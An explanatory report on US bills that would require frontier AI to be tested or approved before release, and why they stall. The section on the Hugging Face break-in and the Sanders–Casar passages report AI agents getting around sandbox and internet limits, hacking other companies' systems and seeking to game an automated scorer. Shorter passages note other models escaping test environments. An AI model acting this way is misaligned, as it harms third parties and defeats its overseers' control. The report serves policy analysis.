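# Bills in Congress that would require advanced AI to be shown safe: what they demand and why they stall

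## What it means to require that AI be shown safe

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have introduced bills to govern the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, out of concern that such systems could help people build weapons, attack computer networks or escape their makers' control. The bills differ most on whether the company that builds a system must prove it safe before going ahead or the government must prove it dangerous before stepping in. Lawyers call this obligation the burden of proof. Whoever carries it loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as evidence about new AI models often is.

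No federal law requires the companies that train AI models to show that a model is safe before they release it. Those companies decide for themselves, though some have voluntarily agreed to let a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary accord on AI regulation with President Trump. Congress still had only bills and discussion drafts on December 4, with no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final law, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

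### Testing, approval and stop orders

A testing requirement obliges a developer to submit a model for testing, but not to achieve a particular result. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in September 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless they take part in a federal testing program and hand over the required materials. Violators would be fined at least $1 million per day. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks that the testers identified, but the bill doesn't set a score that the model must reach.

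An approval requirement is stricter because it bars a developer from releasing a model, or in some versions from developing it, until an authority has accepted the evidence that it is safe. Similarly, a manufacturer cannot sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its trial results. Some Trump administration officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI" in 2026, before an executive order in June disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has issued safety rules, and then require federal approval for deployment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*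 (2026).

With a stop order, the developer may proceed until the government finds the model dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow such orders. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer contested the order at a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying it. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The bill combines stop orders with other kinds of rule, including a requirement that the largest developers hire outside assessors.

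Suppose a developer tests whether a newly trained model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The model helps some volunteers but not others, and specialists disagree about what the results mean. Under a testing requirement, the testers report the disagreement and the developer may release the model the next day. Under an approval requirement, the developer must run more tests or add safeguards until the authority accepts the evidence, which may never happen. If the government can only issue a stop order, the model goes on sale and probably stays on sale, because officials who cannot tell whether it is dangerous will struggle to justify a finding that it is.

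Approval requirements hold back harmless models along with harmful ones, and an agency without good tests could end up imposing a near-ban. Stop orders leave the public exposed while officials gather proof, and the most convincing proof may be harm that has already happened. A testing requirement lets Congress avoid choosing between these errors. It gives officials information they would otherwise lack, but no power to act on it.

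### Training, internal use and release

A rule can apply when a developer trains a model, when the developer uses it internally, or when outsiders get access. Release is the easiest to police because it happens in public. The ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies at release, since the bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it as open source. The duty to join the testing program starts earlier, because the bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who takes steps to begin a training run. But the bill does not require a test result before training or internal use.

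The stop order in the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover development and internal use as well as deployment. The bill does not count a model as deployed if its developer gives it to a third party mainly for evaluation or help with development, so outside testers can examine it before release. The Sanders–Casar pause would apply earliest, to development itself.

### Computing power as a threshold

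All of these bills target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. To cover only these models, legislators need a test that developers can apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Several bills base the test on the amount of computing used in training. Training a model takes an enormous number of operations, which are simple arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

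The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which an earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, writes out in full as 100,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, would take 116 days to reach it. At today's cost of computing, the threshold therefore exempts university laboratories and most start-ups.

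The bills also differ in what computing they count toward the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training to adjust a finished model) or reinforcement learning (training through rewards for good results), so a developer could cross the threshold by putting a great deal of extra training into a smaller model. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition refers only to the computing used to train the system and does not address later modifications. The 2024 bill would have covered a model above the threshold only if it was also broadly capable or designed for outputs in sensitive fields such as biology or cyber operations.

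The computing power used to train a model is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will start to miss models that its drafters would have wanted to cover. The FRONTIER Act requires the responsible official to consider such advances when reviewing the threshold, but it grants authority only to raise the number, and covering those models would require lowering it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose an entirely new definition, which could take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

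For models above the line, the evidence comes largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers may give a model a set of problems and count how many it solves, or they may put it in a situation where it could deceive its operators and watch what happens. ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI has used, is the first kind. In each of its 898 tasks, the model must exploit a software flaw and return a string of data as proof. OpenAI ran the evaluation without some of the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to know the most its models could do (OpenAI, 2026).

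### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 that evaluation turned into a real attack. OpenAI was running its models as agents, meaning each copy could carry out a long series of actions on a computer by itself. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Without instructions from any human, they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models and data.

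OpenAI allowed an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because they had mistakenly received tasks that were impossible to complete as set. This explanation fits OpenAI's figures in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some agents recognized in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment but joined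 the attack anyway.

The accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI said in July that the agents had gone after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not built in such a check. According to the company, most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed.

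OpenAI reported that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between July 13 and July 19, they also got into OpenAI's own research network and gained full administrator access to part of it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it publicly on July 16. It also notified law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Its monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. One OpenAI team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not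 realize what was happening.

The three independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered only part of this story. Their remit excluded the agents' earlier behavior in training and everything after July 13, including the intrusion into OpenAI's network. They had so many long transcripts that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Most of the public information about what they didn't cover comes from OpenAI itself.

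The incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", exposes a gap in any rule that applies only at release. The model chiefly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, and it did the damage during the kind of test that a testing requirement would call for. A stop order would have helped little during the attack, because officials would have had to know whose agents were responsible when even OpenAI did not. An approval requirement covering training or internal use could have applied in time, but it would have helped only if the authority had noticed what OpenAI missed.

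Sponsors of quite different bills have cited the episode. Representative Erin Houchin did so two days after OpenAI's disclosure, in the announcement of the FRONTIER Act, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), calling it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". For her it was an argument for disclosure and outside audits. Sanders and Casar drew a much more drastic conclusion. Their September announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses the agents' messages to argue for halting advanced development altogether. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the same events for a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations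 are lawmakers pushing?*

### How a bill becomes law

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees, which can hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber for a vote. Committees take no action on most bills. If one chamber passes a bill, the other has to pass the same text before it goes to the president to sign or veto. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two actions, both dated July 23: introduction, and referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced in September 2025. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

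## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: no release without federal testing

The testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 requires less of developers than the licensing the two senators favored in 2023. The head of OpenAI also favored licensing at the time.

### Licensing proposals, 2023–2024

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal on May 16, 2023, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT. An IBM executive and the researcher Gary Marcus appeared with him (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Answering Senator John Kennedy, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," with the power to revoke those licenses (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). He also suggested requiring tests before release (DW, *ChatGPT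 chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*).

Blumenthal and Hawley outlined a version of the idea that September. Their outline, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have needed programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could have audited it. The license would therefore have depended mainly on the company's practices, and the outline did not state how well a model had to do in the tests.

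Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023), but the year ended without a licensing bill.

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King also proposed licensing in a letter of April 16, 2024. They wrote to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues who were preparing a plan for AI legislation, and wanted to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. A developer would have had to notify the government before training a model using more than 10^26 operations, build in safeguards, and then undergo an evaluation and obtain a license before release. The licenses would have come in tiers, so that a low-risk model could be released as open source while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The senators did not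 settle who should issue the licenses, but they listed the Department of Energy among four candidates, citing its national laboratories and its experience with classified information.

Schumer's group published its report soon afterwards and largely sidestepped extreme risks, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Romney told the outlet that he still wanted restrictions. In *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, asked the four senators to cover systems that escape human control, not only systems that people misuse.

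The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill on December 19, 2024. It grew out of their framework, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from Hassan's office, but it no longer contained a license. Under the bill's text (U.S. Congress), a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce would design an evaluation, and developers would run it on their own models and send in the results. FedScoop (2024) called this a "take-home test". The office would set a baseline for what a person could do toward making a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without a frontier model, and the evaluation would test for an increase over it. If the office decided that the developer had not reduced the risks enough, it could prohibit release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to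 prison for up to ten years.

An overworked licensing body would have held models back, but under this bill an overworked office would have let them through. The office could choose whether to review a model and had 90 days to finish if it did, and the bill's outright ban on release covered only models that the office had prohibited. The text did not make clear whether a developer had to wait out the 90 days, though it allowed the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines by regulation.

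The senators introduced the bill too late for a vote. That Congress ended fifteen days later, on January 3, 2025, and Romney left the Senate the same day. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

### What the 2025 bill requires

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, has only five sections. It covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill does not exempt small companies, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system, so it could reach a company that reworks another firm's model.

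Each developer would have to participate in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy and, on request, give the department the materials it needs to run the program. These may include the system's code, training data, interface software, weights and details of its architecture. Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer, so companies that sell access to their models guard the weights closely.

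A developer that fails in either duty may not release the system. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, and the text sets no maximum. In the 2024 bill, $1 million a day was the most that officials could charge. The fine applies to a refusal to cooperate even if the developer has released nothing, so a company that kept a model for its own use could be fined for rejecting a request for the weights.

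The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. Its testers would have to try to get models to ignore their safeguards, which is called jailbreaking, using techniques at least as strong as those expected from real attackers. The testing would be classified, with independent outside assessments where feasible. The department would report the risks to the developer and recommend ways to contain them.

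The Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a license outright in 2023, but this bill would have the department work out licensing requirements from test results. If the program took its full 90 days to open, it would have 270 days to test models, analyze the findings and write the plan, so the first plan would be based on few results. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

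### Loss of control and scheming

The tests are supposed to show how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list of such incidents includes use as a weapon by an enemy of the United States, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It is hard to see how a laboratory test of one model would measure the last of these.

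Loss of control is on the list too. The bill defines it as a scenario in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
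- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm. Read literally, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers a customer-service chatbot that talks about football after the company running it told it to discuss only refunds. This breadth matters little in S. 2938 because no penalty depends on the definition, and testers can report trivial and serious failures separately. If Congress later used the same definition in a licensing law, every model would probably fail.

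The bill defines scheming more narrowly, as behavior meant to deceive human designers or operators, including hiding true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. This complicates testing, because a model that hides its abilities from its developer may also hide them from the department's testers.

OpenAI's agents met the loss-of-control definition in several ways when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. S. 2938 would not have required OpenAI to tell the government, because the bill contains no duty to report incidents. The 2023 framework had made an incident-reporting program a condition of the license. The department could have demanded materials about the agents under S. 2938, but it would first have had to know there was a reason to ask.

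### No passing grade

Release depends only on the two duties. The bill sets no minimum score, requires no finding that the model is safe, and gives the department no power to refuse release. It also doesn't require the developer to wait for the results, so on a plain reading, a company that has joined the program and answered every request is in compliance while the tests are still running.

Some coverage made the bill sound stricter than its text. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) referred to fines for each day that a tool operates without "government clearance". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, described developers submitting information for "testing and approval". The announcement from the office of Senator Josh Hawley, the bill's lead sponsor, is closer to the text.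 *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) describes a requirement to submit product information before deployment and argues for the bill on grounds of transparency.

The department might still be able to hold up a release. The bill does not define "participate", sets no time limit on testing and leaves the department to make the requests for materials. Every unanswered request would put the developer out of compliance. Unlike the 2024 bill, S. 2938 gives reviewers no deadline and developers no appeal. Reason reported that Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The department would have no formal veto, but if it were hostile or merely slow, it could come close to exercising one in practice. The bill requires requested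 materials to be "necessary to carry out the program", so a developer's best defense would be to argue in court that they were not.

Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on security regulation, reached a similar view in its *Review* (2025). It said that the bill does not let the department regulate developers, but that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to a de facto regulatory scheme, which it expected to grow into an active one. The plan for permanent oversight gives that prediction some support. The sponsors evidently want the program to lead to further rules, though Congress would have to pass them.

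### Would the bill allow nationalization?

According to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, S. 2938 would mean that the Energy Department "would be allowed to nationalize" an AI company's technology if it judged certain adverse scenarios probable enough.

The bill grants no such power. One of the program's tasks is to develop "proposed options for regulatory or governmental oversight, including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", but this provision only lets the department propose such measures. The options would be for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, and only if it "seems likely to arise". The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Reason's earlier article had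 correctly described the task as recommending measures.

The bill mentions nationalization on purpose, however, and some of its supporters welcome that. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praised the sponsors for raising nationalization as an option, because it suggests that they take superintelligence seriously. Opponents can reasonably object to a federal department drawing up such options at all.

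### Weights, staff and open models

The bill could put copies of the most capable American models in one department. A thief would get the models without the safeguards that companies run around their public products. Classified testing offers some protection, and the Energy Department has long kept nuclear secrets. But S. 2938 has no rules on how the department must store weights, who may see them, or when it must delete them, and it does not mention trade secrets.

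Other sponsors have been more careful about this. The 2024 bill called for procedures to protect proprietary information. The ATOMIC Act, a narrower House bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would also create an Energy Department testing program. It would cover only nuclear-related risks and only companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI development over five years. Those companies would provide "secure access", with protections for trade secrets, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. If the department could test a model securely on the developer's own machines, it would rarely need a copy of the weights.

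The department also probably could not be ready in 90 days. S. 2938 provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News noted. It only calls for the Secretary's plan to suggest any additional funding that a permanent system would need. The 2024 bill, by contrast, authorized $50 million, let its office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, and allowed a year for designing the evaluation. The Energy Department does already have a testing platform called Mjölnir, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory helped build. Energy companies and others can upload AI models to it and attack them to find weaknesses, as reported in FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Mjölnir measures how easily outsiders can manipulate a model or extract data from it, which is different from finding out whether a frontier model is deceiving its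 developer, where methods are less settled.

Open models present another problem, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. S. 2938 would require the developer to join the program before an open-source release, but the developer could then publish the weights however bad the department's report was. The tiered licenses in the 2024 framework would have allowed open release only for low-risk models.

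People who build on open models worry that the bill could cover them, because it does not define a "substantial" modification. A start-up that downloads a very large model and retrains it for hospitals might become a covered developer, with the same minimum fine as OpenAI. But a foreign company that posted its weights online could probably ignore the program, since American officials would struggle to collect the fine.

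Hawley and Blumenthal have publicly focused more on why the government should test models than on how it would test them. When he announced the bill, Hawley said Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labor protections "take a back seat to AI", Nextgov reported. He presented the testing as a way to keep Congress and the public better informed. That is a fair defense of requiring tests in general, but it doesn't settle what would happen to the weights.

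A MIRI analysis supports the bill but argues that its main fault is starting too late. MIRI wants developers to disclose information before they begin training or use a system internally, because otherwise the government can't be confident that it knows what companies have built. The bill does allow somewhat earlier disclosure than this criticism suggests, since the Secretary could demand materials as soon as a developer takes steps toward a training run. But developers don't have to announce a training run, and the Secretary can't request materials about a project she or he doesn't know exists. The notice requirement in the 2024 framework would have closed this gap with little burden on developers.

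### Blackburn's draft and the push for a vote

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, copied the program into a much larger draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, whose full title has initials that spell "TRUMP AMERICA AI". Title VI of the draft repeats S. 2938 almost word for word, including the ban on release, the fine, the deadlines, the seven-year limit and the option of nationalization. It omits the opening statement of purposes, relies on an existing legal definition of AI, and adds no funding or rules for protecting model weights.

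Blackburn's draft puts the testing program in a larger package. Its 17 titles also cover children's online safety, copyright, chatbots, preemption and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Because of these other provisions, a senator might reject the package despite liking the testing program, or accept it despite disliking the program.

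The original bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to press for a vote. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The Hugging Face attack supports their point about industry evaluations better than it supports their bill, because the bill's ban applies only at release.

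At a Senate hearing on September 30, Blumenthal dismissed a White House safety pledge that its backers called "morally binding", saying companies could simply stop being bound by it (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Hawley, who chaired the hearing, concentrated on liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that he promised legislation to make companies pay for damage by agents they had designed recklessly. The legislation would also let prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. He predicted that companies would take more care over training if they knew they would have to pay. Such a law could cover agents that a company uses only internally, unlike the ban on release in S. 2938. But it would apply only after the damage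 was done, and companies would decide how much to test beforehand.

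## The Sanders bills: a halt until federal approval exists

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the federal government to make the final decision on releasing an AI model, which Hawley and Blumenthal would leave to its developer. In 2026 he introduced two bills that would halt work until the government can make that decision. His March bill would stop companies from building data centers, where AI models are trained and run. His September bill, written with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would directly stop the development of advanced models and permanently ban some of them.

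### The data center moratorium

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would take effect the day it became law. It would ban building new AI data centers and upgrading existing ones, and would halt projects already under way. Existing centers could keep running, and the bill wouldn't restrict which models companies could train on them.

A site would count as an AI data center if its operator used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also count, whatever its purpose, if it could draw more than 20 megawatts (about as much power as 16,000 American homes use) and could either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack (a cabinet of computers) or cool its components with liquid. A large new AI data center would easily meet these tests because AI chips use a lot of power and give off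 a lot of heat. A big supercomputer for physics research might meet them too.

Construction could resume only after Congress passed further laws. Those laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Nearby communities could reject new data centers, which would have to create union jobs and could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. One of the laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium is over.

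"Safe and effective" is the standard for new drugs. A drug company proves that its product is effective by showing in trials that it treats a particular disease, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use, so it is unclear what a developer would have to prove beyond safety. S. 4214 demands an approval requirement but leaves the later law to create it and to settle what developers must prove, which agency is in charge, what kind of evidence is needed and what the deadlines are.

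S. 4214 differs from other bills in what would happen if it passed and Congress then did nothing. Companies that oppose regulation can now carry on as before while bills sit in committee, but under S. 4214 the building sites would stay closed until Congress passed another law. Companies would then need that law more than Sanders did, and under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators could block it until they got the terms they wanted.

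The conditions for lifting the moratorium would not bind a later Congress. If it had the votes, it could repeal the moratorium without requiring anyone to approve AI products. Sanders would first need 60 Senate votes to enact the moratorium.

The bill's enforcement is also weak. It sets no fine for a company that builds despite the halt, though the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on each center's energy, water, emissions, noise and wages.

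The bill is much tougher on exports. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban shipments of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. Probably no country would qualify at first, since comparable laws would presumably have to cover union labor and the sharing of wealth as well as the approval of AI products. The ban would therefore apply to Britain and Japan as well as China, and would make it harder for companies to respond to the moratorium by building abroad.

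Many people want fewer data centers for reasons other than AI safety. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities across the country voted on roughly 45 data center measures in the November 2026 midterms, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed, mainly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. S. 4214 links those complaints to federal approval of AI. That might win the bill some extra support, but a law dealing only with electricity bills would not meet its conditions for resuming construction.

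### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their second bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both versions were still in committee in November.

The sponsors gave several incidents as reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models reached the internet from other companies' test environments and got into the systems of three organizations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models hacked another company after a test setup error gave the model internet access, as reported in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

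The sponsors also quoted the companies' promises. In 2023 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments in 2025. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to these commitments.

The bill goes well beyond those promises. It would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also outlaw any system that shows one of six "precursor" characteristics, abilities that could lead to superintelligence. Development of other advanced systems would be paused, and they would then need federal approval.

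### Defining superintelligence

The sponsors raised the threshold for superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people at a wide variety of mental tasks, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so.

OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. If Brockman was right, a ban on systems that "match" human performance would have covered a product that had just gone on sale.

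By September 23, the definition of superintelligence required a system to outperform people. The sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The release does not mention systems that are easy to modify. It is a summary and may omit qualifications in the bill, but the change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" is substantial.

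The new wording still doesn't settle which humans to use for comparison. A model might outperform the average adult in law, medicine and programming but fall short of the best specialists in all three. It is also unclear how to count domains. Excelling at chemistry could count as one domain, or as three if organic chemistry, electrochemistry and toxicology are separate. A developer that wanted to stay legal would compare its model with experts and include domains where it would probably do poorly, such as plumbing and child care.

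A system can also qualify if it is able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The Los Angeles Times described this part of the definition as covering systems able to "plan and execute" such an outcome. A model that was mediocre at most tasks but extremely good at designing viruses might meet it. Testers cannot check for this ability by letting a model try, so officials would have to infer it from smaller tasks, such as planning an attack in a simulation.

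President Trump made the terms more confusing on September 29, when he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, though not in statutes. The new name applies to everything the law currently calls AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order also asks for draft legislation on the definition. If Congress adopted both that change and the Sanders–Casar bill, the law would call an ordinary chatbot "super intelligence" and make it a crime to build "artificial superintelligence".

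### The precursor characteristics

Under the bill, a developer could break the law long before reaching superintelligence. Del Schlangen reported in Reason in November 2026 that the bill names six precursor characteristics, which it describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess or fund a system that displays any of them, or deploy it inside or outside a company.

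The list begins with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and it also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors have also said they want to stop AI from subverting shutdown commands or developing biochemical weapons.

The bill prohibits an unusually long list of acts. The list includes internal deployment, so the bill would cover research prototypes like the one chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban on release would not cover them. The word "fund" could cover investors, and "possess" could cover a university that keeps a copy of an open model on its own computers, even if nobody there runs it.

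The phrase "could lead to" might widen the law much further, because skill at mathematics or at writing good computer code could lead to superintelligence. Prosecutors could argue for a seventh characteristic if courts read the six in the bill as examples. The phrase only explains why those six were included if courts read the list as complete. Congress could settle the matter by stating that it is.

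Casar told reporters on September 23 that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). But as Schlangen noted, the bill uses that term only once and never defines it, so the restriction depends on the much broader wording about automating or greatly accelerating research.

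### Whether today's models would be illegal

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have. His best evidence is the September 23 release in which the sponsors state that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Each statement closely matches a characteristic on the list.

The sponsors are right about current models' hacking abilities, as OpenAI's agents showed in July. There is also good evidence for what they say about research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed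 research tasks that would take its staff days. Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

A defense lawyer might reply that a company has not automated "the process" of research when people still direct all of it and do most of the work, which is a reasonable reading of "automate". Arguing that doubling the pace does not "greatly accelerate" research is harder, although Schlangen accepts that this is debatable. The law would also apply based on a system's capacity, so a company could not avoid it by having its researchers use the model less.

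Casar had been promoting a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the new Congress. When asked on the podcast *Machine Gods* how a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Reason reported. The interview was released on November 11, eight days before Schlangen's article. Casar's answer does not address Schlangen's objection, which is to the definitions in that act.

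A better answer for the sponsors is that they mean to stop some of what companies are doing now. When they introduced the bill, Casar said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". Someone who thinks automated research could soon produce an uncontrollable system will not see interrupting it as a flaw in the bill.

But that answer supports a narrower law than the one they introduced. AI that greatly accelerates research may only be helping researchers rather than replacing them by developing new AI "instead of humans." If the sponsors intend to take existing models out of use, they have not told the public. Their releases describe a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development, which suggests that people could keep the AI products they already use.

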